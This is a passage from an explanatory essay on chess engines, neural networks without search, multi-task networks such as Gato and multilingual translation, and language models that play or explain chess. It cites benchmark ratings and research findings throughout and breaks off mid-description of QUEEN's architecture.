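Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine that follows AlphaZero's design, with a large neural network and a Monte Carlo tree search. Volunteers contribute the computing power to train it. Its programmers don't tell it about threats or pawn pairs.

Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind (2024) also removed the search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, they trained a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, to imitate Stockfish 16. Stockfish annotated positions from 10 million games, which gave 15 billion training examples. The largest transformer had 270 million weights. The program uses the network to estimate the value of every legal move, then plays the move with the highest value without examining possible replies.

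The transformer played at grandmaster level and did well in positions it hadn't trained on. Ruoss and colleagues found that strong play appeared only with enough data and a large enough network. Even then, the transformer fell short of Stockfish, its teacher, and they wrote that perfect distillation was "still beyond reach".

| | Stockfish | Leela | DeepMind's transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search during play | Alpha-beta | Monte Carlo tree search | None |
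| What the network estimates | Value of a position | Good moves and likely result | Value of each legal move |
| Rating | 3652 | 3444 | 2895 |
| Where the rating comes from | Computer rating list | Same list | Fast games on Lichess |

*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives these ratings, the first two as of April 2026. Only those two are comparable, because Lichess is a website for human players and its ratings come from a different pool.

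Some of the transformer's weakness came from its training. Ruoss and colleagues had divided the range of possible values into intervals and trained the network to pick the right one. *Stop Regressing* (2024) describes a target that also gives some credit to neighbouring intervals, so that a near miss is penalised less than a distant one. On 10,000 chess puzzles, a transformer trained this way closed the gap with a version of AlphaZero that used 400 search simulations for each move. The original transformer had beaten AlphaZero's network only when that network played without search. Puzzles have a clear solution, however, so success on them doesn't guarantee equally strong play over a whole game.

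The transformer still depended on search, because it learned from Stockfish's evaluations and Stockfish had searched every position before evaluating it. The search took place when the training data was prepared instead of during the game. Stockfish's own training also depends on another engine. For Stockfish 18, the developers trained networks on more than 100 billion positions with evaluations from Leela, and for Stockfish 19 they used a strong Leela network to evaluate all their training positions. Leela's large, slow network helps train Stockfish's small, fast one. This distillation from one chess specialist to another makes Stockfish a stronger specialist.

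### Look-ahead inside the network

A network that plays well without search might only recognise familiar patterns, or it might look ahead internally. Jenner and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, using Leela's network with the search turned off. They chose tactical puzzles that have a single best line and are hard to solve without considering future moves.

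In one experiment, researchers replaced the network's intermediate results for a single square with results from a different position, and measured how much this reduced the network's preference for the correct move. The replacement made little difference for most squares, but had an unusually large effect for squares where pieces would land later in the winning line.

The researchers also studied attention, the part of the transformer that passes information between squares, and found a connection that seemed to carry information about later moves to the network's choice of its next move. Setting this connection to zero did much more damage than they would have expected from one among so many.

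These interventions are better evidence than a correlation because they show that the network uses the information when it chooses a move, though not how it does so. Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play for each puzzle, so they couldn't say whether the network compares alternatives, as a real search would. They also noted that look-ahead may help more in chess than in most tasks.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the network it studied considers several alternative sequences of moves and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks ahead varies greatly between positions.

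The network may not always act on this ability. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines "forgotten" puzzles, where the network seems to find the right move partway through its calculations but gives a different answer at the end. The study repeats Jenner's tests on these puzzles and concludes that the network does look ahead, but that preferences learned in training override the result.

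The network has therefore learned to do part of the job that programmers once gave to the search, although nobody designed it to. Leela still runs a separate search during games, which can follow far more lines than the network and correct it when its top-ranked move is wrong.

### Championship results

The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) is the best-known regular competition between these designs. Each season, the two strongest engines play a 100-game final. Leela beat Stockfish in the finals of 2019 and early 2020, but Stockfish has won every final since. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* lists the winning scores.

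| Final | Stockfish's evaluation | Opponent | Stockfish's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | Hand-written | Leela | 47.5 |
| Mid-2020 | Hand-written | Leela | 53.5 |
| Autumn 2020 | Hybrid | Leela | 54.5 |
| 2025 | Neural network | Leela | 57.5 |
| Early 2026 | Neural network with threat inputs | Reckless | 59 |

Stockfish had already regained the title before it adopted NNUE, so the network can't be the only reason for its success. Expectations for the network were still high. *The TCEC19 Computer Chess Superfinal* reports that the new version had looked extremely strong in private engine matches, played on weaker hardware and with less time. Leela also improved during these years, so Stockfish had to improve faster to increase its lead.

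In 2026 Leela missed the final for the first time in several seasons, and the newcomer Reckless took its place. Leela remained competitive in shorter events, reaching the final of the TCEC's knockout cup that November and losing to Stockfish by 12.5 to 11.5.

In chess, designing specialised parts to work together has helped more than adding them side by side. Stockfish gained about 90 points from a network built to suit its search, and about two from keeping a second evaluation alongside it. But the strongest engine still keeps its search separate from its network, and the program that dropped the search is weaker than the engine it learned from. The extra strength has also been limited to chess.

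### Fischer random chess

Fischer random chess is a useful test of how far that strength extends, because it is so close to standard chess. The back-row pieces start in a shuffled order, which is the same for both players. In the double version, each player gets a different order. The rules are otherwise the same except for castling, and after twenty moves a position can look like one from a standard game.

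Stockfish was good at Fischer random chess before its network had trained on it. It won the TCEC's Fischer random event in 2019 with its hand-written evaluation, and again in November 2020 with a network. In the 2020 final against Leela, it won eight games, drew 42 and lost none. Skill at standard chess clearly helped with the variant.

Stockfish's developers added Fischer random positions to the training data for version 15.1. According to the release notes, the largest gains were in that variant, up to 50 Elo points in the double version. The extra examples should have made little difference if the network had already learned all the chess that the variant requires.

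The evidence has two weaknesses. The same release introduced a new network design, which probably accounts for some of the gain. Shuffled positions are also less balanced and may produce fewer draws, so the same improvement in play could give a larger Elo difference. But the developers attributed the pattern to the new data, and it's hard to see why a new design alone would help most in the variant they had just added.

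Even a game with the same board and pieces seems to have needed its own training data for the best results. The limitation is mild, since Stockfish was already winning tournaments without that data. But it is a reason to doubt that getting even better at chess would improve performance on less similar tasks, which would need different inputs as well as different training examples.

### Positions that Stockfish misjudges

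Stockfish doesn't have the best judgement in every position, even in standard chess. The essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives the example of a fortress, a position that the side with fewer pieces can defend indefinitely. In the example, White has extra rooks but no way to use them. A beginner can see that Black can draw by moving the king back and forth.

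Stockfish evaluated the position as a win for White. A game is drawn if 50 moves pass without a capture or a pawn move, and the evaluation changed only when the search came close enough to that limit. The essay concludes that Stockfish isn't better than all humans in all chess situations, though it would easily beat any of them in a game. It argues that an AI could likewise defeat people in a conflict while being worse than them at some tasks.

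Such errors also occur in real games between engines. The blog post *Season 27 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) describes two games where a rook held out against a queen in a fortress, including one where Stockfish's evaluation showed a win for a while.

A commenter on the essay attributed Stockfish's weakness with fortresses to the way its changes are tested. Each change must perform well in thousands of test games, and fortresses are so rare that code to recognise them hardly affects the results and may not justify its complexity. On this view, someone could probably make a version that handled fortresses better but played slightly worse overall. The author replied that the problem was more fundamental, because engines evaluate positions piece by piece while people can grasp a whole plan. He mentioned composed puzzles with solutions hundreds of moves long, which people can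 follow because every move is forced.

The evidence since then favours the commenter, at least on fortresses. Stockfish's developers say version 18 evaluates them significantly better than earlier versions did, partly because the search now adjusts the network's evaluations using patterns it has found. The essay also claimed that Leela did no better than Stockfish on such positions. That may have been true of its examples, but *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) shows a fortress in which a network from the same line of work as Leela's finds the only drawing move and correctly evaluates the position as equal.

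## One network trained on many tasks, 2015 to 2025

AlphaGo Zero's policy and value networks benefited from sharing weights, but both worked on Go. AlphaZero doesn't show whether unrelated skills also benefit, because it used a separate network for each game. Other researchers, however, have trained single networks on many video games, languages and robot tasks.

### Joining game specialists by distillation

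By 2015 DeepMind had a method, DQN (deep Q-network), that learned to play Atari console games from the screen images and the score. It trained a separate network for each game.

*Policy Distillation* (Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2015) combined several of these networks into one. Each trained DQN played its own game as a teacher. For every screen, the researchers recorded its estimate of the future score after each possible action. A new network, the student, learned from these recordings, alternating between games. All the games shared about 90% of the student's weights. Each game also had a few final layers of its own, and a label selected which ones to use.

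The student didn't copy the estimates themselves. Two actions often lead to almost the same score, and the size of the scores varies between games. The researchers therefore turned the estimates into probabilities:

probability of an action = exp(estimate/τ) / sum of exp(estimate/τ) for all actions

If the estimates for two actions are 10.00 and 10.02, τ = 1 gives probabilities of 49.5% and 50.5%, so the student learns almost nothing about which action is better. Rusu and colleagues chose τ = 0.01, which gives probabilities of 12% and 88%.

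The table gives the results for three games as percentages of the teacher's score. In joint training, one DQN learned all three games without teachers.

| Game | Joint training | One student for all three games | A separate student for each game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 90.3% | 102.0% | 103.5% |
| Pong | 74.1% | 104.4% | 100.9% |
| Q*bert | 86.9% | 150.1% | 155.0% |
| Geometric mean | 83.5% | 116.9% | 117.4% |

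The student that learned several games beat its teachers, but students that learned only one game did just as well, so the improvement came from distillation rather than from combining the teachers.

With ten games, the shared student averaged 89.3% of its teachers' scores. It was much better than its teacher at Seaquest (154.7%) and much worse at Space Invaders (31.8%). Ten small students, one for each game, did better than the shared student, averaging 108.3% with about 4.3 million weights in total, compared with its 6.8 million. Rusu and colleagues didn't test whether the shared student could learn new games faster.

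*Actor-Mimic* (Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov, 2015) trained one student network to imitate eight teachers, one for each game. The student was the same size as a single teacher. Its average scores ranged from 27.5% of the teacher's in Seaquest to 288% in Atlantis, but the Atlantis figure is misleading because that teacher's results varied so much. When best scores were compared instead, the student reached 108% of its teacher's score in Atlantis and was below its teacher in every other game.

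The test on new games used a larger student trained on 13 games. Its last layer was removed, and the remaining weights became the starting point for a DQN that learned a new game in the usual way. The table compares this DQN's scores with those of a DQN that started from random weights.

| New game | Random start, 2 million frames | Pretrained, 2 million frames | Random start, 10 million frames | Pretrained, 10 million frames |
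|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 5.3 | 102.1 | 258.7 | 311.3 |
| Video Pinball | 8,549 | 25,821 | 11,893 | 123,337 |
| Star Gunner | 469 | 302 | 45,322 | 53,642 |
| Krull | 6,193 | 7,279 | 6,005 | 7,835 |
| Road Runner | 988 | 5,119 | 31,647 | 31,416 |
| Gopher | 579 | 613 | 1,539 | 1,142 |
| Robotank | 7.0 | 4.5 | 34.0 | 23.0 |

Parisotto and colleagues found that pretraining clearly sped up learning in Breakout, Video Pinball and Star Gunner. The speed-up in Star Gunner was largest for a second version of the student, which had also learned to predict its teachers' intermediate results. This version scored 4,570 after two million frames. Pretraining helped a little at the start in Krull and Road Runner, had no clear benefit in Gopher, and slowed learning in Robotank.

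The researchers think training transferred to Breakout and Video Pinball because both resemble Pong, one of the 13 training games. In all three, the player hits a moving ball with a paddle. Robotank was the only game with a first-person 3D view. The transfer was real, but it depended heavily on the new game.

### Interference and forgetting

Joint training went badly in both studies. Rusu and colleagues' DQN, trained on ten games, did no better than chance on most of them. Parisotto and colleagues' version learned a few of its eight games, such as Boxing and Enduro, reasonably well but made almost no progress in others, such as Pong.

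One cause is interference, where a network learns several tasks at once and improving at one makes it worse at another. Forgetting is the corresponding problem when it learns them one after another. *Exploring the effects of robotic design on learning and neural control* (2023) describes both as a failure to find weights that suit all the tasks, even though such weights may exist.

Suppose a network evaluates positions for ordinary chess and for a variant in which the aim is to lose. In one position, the right evaluation is +1 for chess and −1 for the variant, but the network can give only one number, w. The total squared error is

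(w − 1)² + (w + 1)²

If the network learns both games together, the best it can do is w = 0, with an error of 1 in each game. If it learns chess first and the variant afterwards, w moves to +1 and then to −1. The error is then 0 in the variant and 4 in chess, so the network has forgotten chess.

Adding a label to the input solves this problem. If the label s is +1 for chess and −1 for the variant, the network can output s and be right both times. *Same State, Different Task* (2021) studies conflicts of this kind, in which tasks look the same but have different goals. A network with a single output forgot its first task almost completely, even with established methods for reducing forgetting. The paper's solution is to give each task its own output.

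A network can also forget when its tasks conflict less directly. *Disentangled Representations in Neural Models* (2016) explains that an ordinary network has no weights set aside for a particular task, so training on a new task changes all of them by similar amounts, including those the old task needs. *Multi-task Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that one remedy, elastic weight consolidation, greatly reduced forgetting by penalising changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. In that study, an agent that had learned several tasks had some advantage when learning a related one, but without the remedy it forgot its old tasks just as specialists did.

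Rusu and colleagues also blamed the failure of joint training on differences in reward size and the instability of learning to predict future scores. Distillation avoids both problems because each teacher has already learned its game and the student learns only from probabilities between 0 and 1. This makes specialists easier to combine, but the ten-game student still lost some performance.

### Translation between unseen language pairs

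Johnson, Schuster and colleagues at Google (2016) got a new ability from a shared network. In *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, they trained one network on several language pairs, using the same weights for all of them. They added only a marker at the start of each sentence to name the language to translate into. Each training batch mixed the language pairs, which prevented the network from forgetting one while it learned another.

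One model learned to translate only from Portuguese to English and from English to Spanish. When the researchers gave it a Portuguese sentence and the marker for Spanish, it translated the sentence directly into Spanish. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how closely it matches a human one.

| Portuguese to Spanish | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Two neural translations, through English | 30.91 |
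| Network trained directly on this pair | 31.50 |
| Shared network trained on Portuguese–English and English–Spanish, one direction each | 21.62 |
| Shared network trained on both directions of each | 24.75 |
| The same network after a little Portuguese–Spanish training | 31.77 |

This goes beyond coverage, because the network could translate between two languages without having seen any examples of that pair. But a programmer could get a better result by chaining two translations, like the hand-written chain in the introduction. The shared network took half as long as the chain, though, and it reached the highest score in the table with about a tenth as much Portuguese–Spanish data as the direct network.

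Johnson and colleagues think the network represents a sentence's meaning in a form that depends little on its language. The part that writes Spanish can then work from a Portuguese sentence, although it was trained only with English ones. This would also explain why training in the reverse directions helped, even though translating from Portuguese to Spanish doesn't require reading Spanish or writing Portuguese. The extra training would make the network more likely to represent all three languages in the same way.

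To look for such a representation, the researchers gave another model 74 sentences in English, Japanese and Korean and compared its intermediate results. These grouped by meaning, with all three languages in the same group. In the Portuguese–Spanish model, the results for many direct translations were in a separate region, and those translations tended to be worse. A translation tended to score lower the further its intermediate results were from those of the same sentence in a trained direction (a correlation of −0.42). The correlation is only moderate, but it links the new ability to the shared representation.

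Direct translation worked less well between unrelated languages. A larger model scored 9.14 when translating directly from Spanish to Japanese and 18.00 when translating through English.

Sharing could also worsen translation for the language pairs the network had trained on. A model for 12 pairs was on average 5.6% worse than separate models when it was the size of one of them, and 2.5% worse when it was about two and a half times as large. Even the larger version had less than a quarter of the separate models' combined weights. But when the shared model translated several languages only into English, it beat the separate ones in all eight comparisons, by up to 1.27 points. In that setup, all the training examples helped it learn to write English.

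### Gato's 604 tasks

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) described Gato, a DeepMind network that handled tasks from separate fields. It could play Atari games, caption pictures, hold simple conversations and stack blocks with a robot arm. Gato was a transformer with about 1.2 billion weights. The researchers converted words, pieces of images, button presses and joint movements into one series of numbers, and trained Gato to predict the next word or action, as a language model predicts the next word.

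Gato learned 604 tasks, mostly by imitating recordings of specialists. The researchers usually showed it which task to do by prompting it with part of a successful demonstration. Gato scored at least half as well as the specialist on more than 450 of the 604 tasks, on a scale where random actions score zero.

Gato covered a wide range of tasks, but half of a specialist's score can still be poor performance. Gato matched or beat the average human in 23 Atari games, while a network of the same size and design trained only on Atari beat the average human in 44. Reed and colleagues suggested that a larger Gato might catch up. They had kept it small so that it could control a robot in real time.

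To test whether training on other tasks helped with new ones, Reed and colleagues removed four tasks from the training data. They trained smaller versions of Gato on different selections of the remaining data, then gave each version a limited number of demonstrations of a removed task. For comparison, another version began with random weights.

| New task | Effect of training on everything | Effect of training on text and images only |
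|---|---|---|
| Swinging up and balancing a pole | Best result | No benefit |
| Assembling an object with a simulated robot arm | Best result, by a small margin | Worse than no pretraining |
| Collecting apples in a 3D maze | No better than training on similar mazes alone | Some benefit |
| Atari boxing | Worse than no pretraining | Worse than no pretraining |

On the pole and robot arm tasks, the version trained only on tasks from the same family came second to one that had also trained on other families, so the extra data helped. In the maze, training on similar tasks was enough to get close to the maximum score. Training on text and images alone also helped in the maze, probably because its scenes look fairly natural. It didn't help with the pole or the arm, probably because those tasks provide no images. Even training on other Atari games didn't help with boxing, and the researchers suspected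 that boxing looked too different from everything else in the data.

In another test, a real robot had to stack a blue block on a green one after 500 demonstrations. Gato, which had already learned to stack red on blue, succeeded 60% of the time. A network trained only on demonstrations of the new task succeeded once in 200 attempts. This is a large gain, but the new task was very similar to the old one.

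Gato still needed further training for each new task. In early experiments, showing it a demonstration of an unfamiliar task made little difference, partly because it could process only a short piece of the demonstration at once. It therefore did badly if "general" means able to learn a task quickly from a few examples.

Gato nevertheless set off a public argument. Nando de Freitas, one of its creators, claimed that general intelligence was now a matter of scale. O'Reilly's *Closer to AGI?*, a commentary on the debate, disagreed, arguing that a chess program that could explain its moves and the alternatives it had rejected would be more valuable than a model with 600 different abilities. Such a program would need only two abilities, chess and language, but it would have to use them together. Gato's 604 tasks mostly tested abilities one at a time, so its score is little evidence of whether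 it could combine them.

### One transformer for 41 Atari games

*Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Lee, Nachum and colleagues, 2022) trained a similar network only on Atari games. The network learned from recordings of DQN agents at every stage of training. Simply imitating these recordings would also reproduce the less-trained agents' mistakes, so the network learned to predict the future score as well as the next action. During play, it picked a score that was high but still plausible, then an action that fitted that score.

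A single network with 200 million weights learned 41 games from recorded play. It averaged 126% of human performance, compared with an average of 101% for the recordings, but agents trained on a single game did better still.

The researchers also tested it on five games they had left out, including Pong and Space Invaders, after further training on 1% of the usual data for each game. It learned them better than any other method in the comparison, and larger versions did better than smaller ones. The main comparison doesn't include the same transformer without pretraining, so the model's lead could partly come from its design. The researchers trained a different method, CQL, with and without pretraining, which is a fairer test. CQL did better on the new games when it had first learned the other 41.

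This result seems to contradict Gato's boxing result and some of Actor-Mimic's results. The studies used different games and methods, so the disagreement may have several causes. Lee and colleagues note that all their games use the same kind of images and the same set of actions, and don't claim that their results would hold elsewhere.

### Robots and 3D worlds

Rusu's student network had fewer than seven million weights, and even Gato was small compared with today's language models, so their weaknesses don't show what a larger shared network could do. Later projects also trained one network on many tasks, but often chose tasks that had more in common.

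*RoboCat* (2023) used Gato's training procedure for 253 tasks on several kinds of robot arm, simulated and real. After learning a new task from 100 to 1,000 human demonstrations, RoboCat practised it and produced more examples, which became training data for the next version.

DeepMind's SIMA follows written instructions in many 3D video games. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) reports "early signs of transfer across environments". SIMA could also carry out basic skills in games it had never trained on, though many tasks were still beyond it. This is a stronger result than Gato's, which depended on further training, but 3D games have much more in common than Gato's tasks did, since actions such as walking to a tree are similar in most of them.

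SIMA's successor connects this kind of game experience to a large general-purpose model. *SIMA 2* (2025) reports that the new agent can hold a conversation, reason about what to do and complete complex tasks in unfamiliar worlds, including photorealistic scenes generated by another AI system, Genie 3. It can also improve in a new world by learning from its own attempts. It still has trouble with very long tasks that require many steps of reasoning and checking.

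SIMA 2 has to understand a request, interpret what it sees and act, so it combines skills that Gato mostly used separately. It's hard to say how much of this ability comes from training on many games, because the general-purpose model it is built on had already learned a great deal about language and images before it controlled a game character.

### When sharing helps

In these experiments, tasks usually helped each other when one representation could capture something they shared, such as a moving ball, the meaning of a sentence or the layout of a 3D space. This explains why Pong helped with Breakout and why direct translation worked better between Portuguese and Spanish than between Spanish and Japanese. It also fits the gain from AlphaGo Zero's combined network.

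Some of the failures show that shared structure isn't enough. Ordinary chess and the variant where players try to lose have the same board and pieces, but a network that can't tell them apart will play at least one of them badly. The successful systems all had some way to identify the task, such as a label, a language marker, a demonstration or a written instruction.

*Modular Networks Prevent Catastrophic Interference in Model-Based Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schiewer and Wiskott, 2021) tested networks that predict how an environment will respond to an agent's actions, which is similar to what MuZero learns about a game. In its experiments, a single network trained on several tasks confused the tasks with one another, and performance improved notably when the same number of weights was divided into isolated parts, one for each task. The paper also points out that related tasks commonly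 benefit from sharing a network when it learns only how to act.

The size of the network matters too, because tasks that have a lot in common can still compete for a limited number of weights. Google's model for 12 language pairs came closer to matching the separate models as it grew, and Gato was weaker at Atari than a network of the same size trained only on Atari.

The explanation's biggest weakness is that it's easy to apply after the fact. People can usually find something the tasks share when pretraining helps, or a difference between them when it doesn't. Robotank's 3D view is a reasonable explanation for its poor result, but nobody had measured in advance how similar the game was to the others. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers still haven't quantified how forgetting in reinforcement learning depends on task similarity. Translation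 provides better support, because linguists had classified Portuguese and Spanish as close relatives long before anyone trained the network.

On this evidence, a chess network and a translation network would gain little from sharing weights. Written commentary on chess games could change that, because it describes positions and plans in ordinary language.

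## Chess inside language models, 2020 to 2026

Language models learn from writing about chess, including books, game records and forum discussions. Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Exploring Collaboration between a Language and a Non-Language Agent* that this is more than most experts will study in a lifetime, yet the models play much worse than experts. Chess engines have the opposite weakness, because they play superbly but can't explain a move.

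Researchers have tried to get both abilities into one system by using general language models as they are, by training language models on chess, and by connecting language models to chess networks.

### Language models without a chess component

In 2023 the researcher Nicholas Carlini found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct could play chess when given the game so far as a standard list of moves, which it continued as it would any other text. According to *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025), deeper analysis showed that the model was relying on memorised patterns.

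In *LLM Chess*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had more than 50 models each play 30 games against an opponent that picked its moves at random. At each turn, the model could get the current board, get a list of legal moves, or make a move. It wasn't given the earlier moves.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, won 45.4% of these games on average, compared with 0.7% for other models. The other models lost 71.9% of their games because they made invalid requests or didn't settle on a legal move in time.

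A few of the best models then played Dragon 1, an engine with adjustable strength. OpenAI's o3, at its low effort setting, got the highest rating, 758. That is slightly above the average on chess.com, a large website for human players.

The results also depended on the format, so a language model's chess rating partly reflects the set-up. OpenAI's o4-mini, at low effort, scored 73.3% against the random player in the standard set-up and 95% when it received the board in the notation that engines use. Grok 3 Mini scored 61.7% in the standard set-up and 63.3% with the engine notation. When Kolasani and colleagues removed the list of legal moves, Grok 3 Mini's score fell to 36.7%, but o4-mini's rose to 86.7%.

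Google DeepMind and the data science platform Kaggle also run Game Arena, a competition where language models play one another. When it added poker and the party game Werewolf, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led all its rankings, including chess, according to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*. Google makes both models, but the result of a chess game leaves little room for favouritism.

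The highest ratings come from *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, a Princeton study in which Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) compared a chess-playing language model called QUEEN with general models at high effort. They rated Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071.

### Why the ratings don't fit on one scale

The ratings of 758 and 2201 come from different pools, so they don't establish that language models improved by that much in about a year. ChessArena shows how much the choice of pool can affect a rating.

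| Test | Opponents | What fixes the scale | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Chess | Dragon 1 at low strength | Estimated chess.com ratings | o3 (low effort) 758 |
| ChessArena | Mostly other language models | New players start at 1500 | o3 1948, Maia-1100 2220, random player 1524 |
| Princeton test | Eight engines | Lichess ratings | Gemini 3.1 Pro 2201, GPT-5.6 Sol 2071 |

The model o3 has a rating of 758 in one test and 1948 in another. The tests gave it different instructions and possibly different amounts of time to think, but their rating scales also differ greatly. In ChessArena, a player who chooses moves at random has a rating of 1524, which would be respectable for a person on Lichess.

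Maia-1100, a program that imitates human amateurs, is rated about 1600 on Lichess and 2220 in ChessArena. Gemini 3.1 Pro is about 600 points ahead of it on the Lichess scale, but the two would appear level on a single list that mixed the two scales.

Language models have still probably improved a lot at chess. In 2025, no language model in ChessArena could beat Maia-1100. The Princeton ratings for Gemini and Sol are far above an average player's but well below 2470, the median Lichess rating of FIDE Masters, whose title is two levels below grandmaster. The size of the improvement is unknown because nobody has given all these models the same test.

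### Training a language model on chess

In 2020 David Noever and two colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on records of chess games. Kolasani and colleagues say that studies of this kind led to more legal moves and better openings, but point out that the researchers didn't test the models in full live games.

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried using reinforcement learning, which had worked well for mathematics, to teach chess to three small models (3 to 8 billion weights). For each puzzle position, the model wrote several attempts, each with some reasoning and a move. Training then made the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

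Hwang and colleagues compared two ways of scoring a language model's chess moves during training. One gave 1 point for the correct move and 0 for any other. The other used DeepMind's chess transformer to estimate the chance of winning after the move. Suppose the best move leaves a 90% chance of winning and another leaves 85%. They score 1 and 0 under the first method, but 0.90 and 0.85 under the second, so the model also learns that the other move is quite good. The second method is a form of distillation from a chess specialist to a language model.

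The second method generally worked better. Two of the three models failed to learn at all with the first. No model got much more than 25 to 30% of the puzzle positions right, compared with 66.5% for a chess model rated 1800.

The researchers first suspected that the models reasoned badly. They trained two of the models on 1,000 examples of o3's reasoning before the reinforcement learning. Both then wrote fuller analyses, but neither did better on the puzzles, and one did worse.

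Further tests measured the models' chess ability before any of this training. Each model received a position and up to five legal moves, and had to write down the resulting position. No model ever got it right. When the task was to pick the better of two moves, the best model was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing.

Hwang and colleagues concluded that the models' original training had included too little chess. In their view, reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a model can already do, and it works for mathematics because models have been trained on so much of it. Their conclusion and Harini and colleagues' remark about chess literature can both be true, despite the apparent conflict. A huge amount of chess writing is still a tiny part of a language model's training text, and chess books rarely show the whole board after every move.

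If this explanation is right, reinforcement learning should work better for a model that has already learned some chess. Liu and colleagues came close to testing this with Qwen3-8B, another small model. They first trained it on written discussions of chess and on games from ChessArena, then used reinforcement learning, with Stockfish evaluating the moves.

| Qwen3-8B | Legal moves, without a list to choose from | Moves among Stockfish's top three, with a list |
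|---|---|---|
| Before chess training | 9.8% | 13.4% |
| After training on discussions and games | 66.3% | 23.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 87.6% | 40.2% |

Reinforcement learning helped considerably here, as expected if the explanation is correct. But the two studies used different models and tests, and the final model still solved only 10.5% of complete puzzles. Liu and colleagues also report improvements in programming, mathematics and logic.

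Training a language model on much more chess data can greatly improve its play. In *Causal Masking on Spatial Data*, Junkin and Nathanson (2025) trained a Llama model with 1.3 billion weights on positions labelled with Stockfish's best move. The model's rate of finding that move rose from 0.6% to about 58%, and 99.91% of its moves were legal. They estimated the model's rating at 2630 from 1,000 games against each of several levels of Stockfish.

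A language model breaks text into short pieces, and Llama's usual method treated "pk", a pawn next to a king, as one piece. Training failed until Junkin and Nathanson split the text into single characters. A network they trained from scratch on the same kind of data found the best move slightly more often than Llama did, so there's no sign that Llama's knowledge of language helped. The comparison isn't exact, because the other network could process the whole position at once, while Llama had to process it from left to right.

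The training also rewarded Llama only for choosing the right move. The language model became a strong chess specialist, but the tests measured only its chess, so they don't show whether it could still hold a conversation.

### Search inside and outside the model

Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, trained a model from random weights on text containing only game commands, positions, moves and values. The model has 2.7 billion weights and the same design as Google's Gemini language model, but it has not learned ordinary English.

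The model plays chess, Fischer random chess, Connect Four and Hex with a single set of weights, whereas AlphaZero needed a separate network for each game. A command at the start of the text specifies the game. The model can list the legal moves with an estimated value for each, and write out the position that results from a move.

The researchers added search in two ways. In the first, external search, a separate program runs a Monte Carlo tree search like AlphaZero's and calls the model at each new position. AlphaZero's search relied on a programmed copy of the rules, but external search can use the model's own predictions of what happens after each move. If the model's output is malformed, the program gives that branch a value of minus infinity, so the search never returns there.

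In internal search, the model writes out the search itself. Schultz and colleagues converted search trees into text and trained the model to produce similar ones. These trees were up to three levels deep, with two to five moves at each point. In one example, the model first chose a move to d6, but when it wrote out a search, it found a capture on g6, the only winning move.

With external search, the model reached grandmaster level while considering about 100 to 1,000 moves per decision. Internal search also improved as the model wrote larger trees. Search therefore still helped a network that already played well, as it had helped AlphaZero and Leela. But internal search no longer needs a separate program, since the same network proposes moves, evaluates positions and compares the results.

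### Calling a chess engine

The simplest way to give a language model chess skill is to let it call an engine as a tool. If the model copies the position and the move correctly, the pair plays as well as the engine, but this is only coverage.

Explaining the move is harder. An engine might return a knight move to c2 with a probability of 0.34 and a value of +0.12, but no reason for the move. The language model has to supply the reason, and its own understanding of chess may be poor.

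Harini and colleagues built LLAMIA to find out how much information is lost when an engine's output is turned into text. They connected Leela's network, whose weights stay fixed, to the language model Qwen3-14B. Whenever the language model queries a position, it receives the usual list of moves and values along with Leela's internal results, which a small trained network converts into 32 extra inputs that take up the same space as 32 pieces of text.

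For comparison, the researchers trained a second version that received only the text. Both versions worked on six tasks, including imitating human players of different strengths, estimating how difficult or interesting a puzzle is, and commenting on games. An engine can't do these tasks alone, because its output contains nothing about what people find interesting or the mistakes they make.

The version with access to Leela's internal results did better on all six tasks throughout training. The text-only version made no progress on commentary or on judging how interesting a puzzle was. It also tended to follow the engine's recommendation whatever the task, while LLAMIA learned to query hypothetical positions. The difference remained when the researchers enlarged the language model from 4 billion to 14 billion weights.

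This comparison is more informative than the one with GPT-5.1. LLAMIA matched or beat GPT-5.1 even when GPT-5.1 could call Leela as a tool, but LLAMIA had trained on these tasks, with rewards based on the same measures as the tests, and GPT-5.1 hadn't. Someone who only wants good moves still has little reason to build anything more complicated than a language model that calls a chess engine.

### How QUEEN connects Leela to a language model

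QUEEN also combines a Leela network with a language model, but its main purpose is to choose a strong move and explain it. Bhaskar and colleagues used these parts:

| Part | Weights | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Leela's BT5 network | 240 million | Processes the position |
| Bridge | About 470 million | Passes Leela's results to the language model |
| SmolLM3-3B | About 3 billion | Writes the move and the explanation |

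Leela's network has 15 layers, and each produces a list of 1,024 numbers for every square of the board. The bridge gives the language model access to these lists through a method called cross-attention. At each point in the text, the bridge turns the language model's current state into a query and compares it with all 64 squares. The squares that match best get the largest weights, and the bridge takes a weighted average of their information:

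new state = old state + gate × weighted average of the squares

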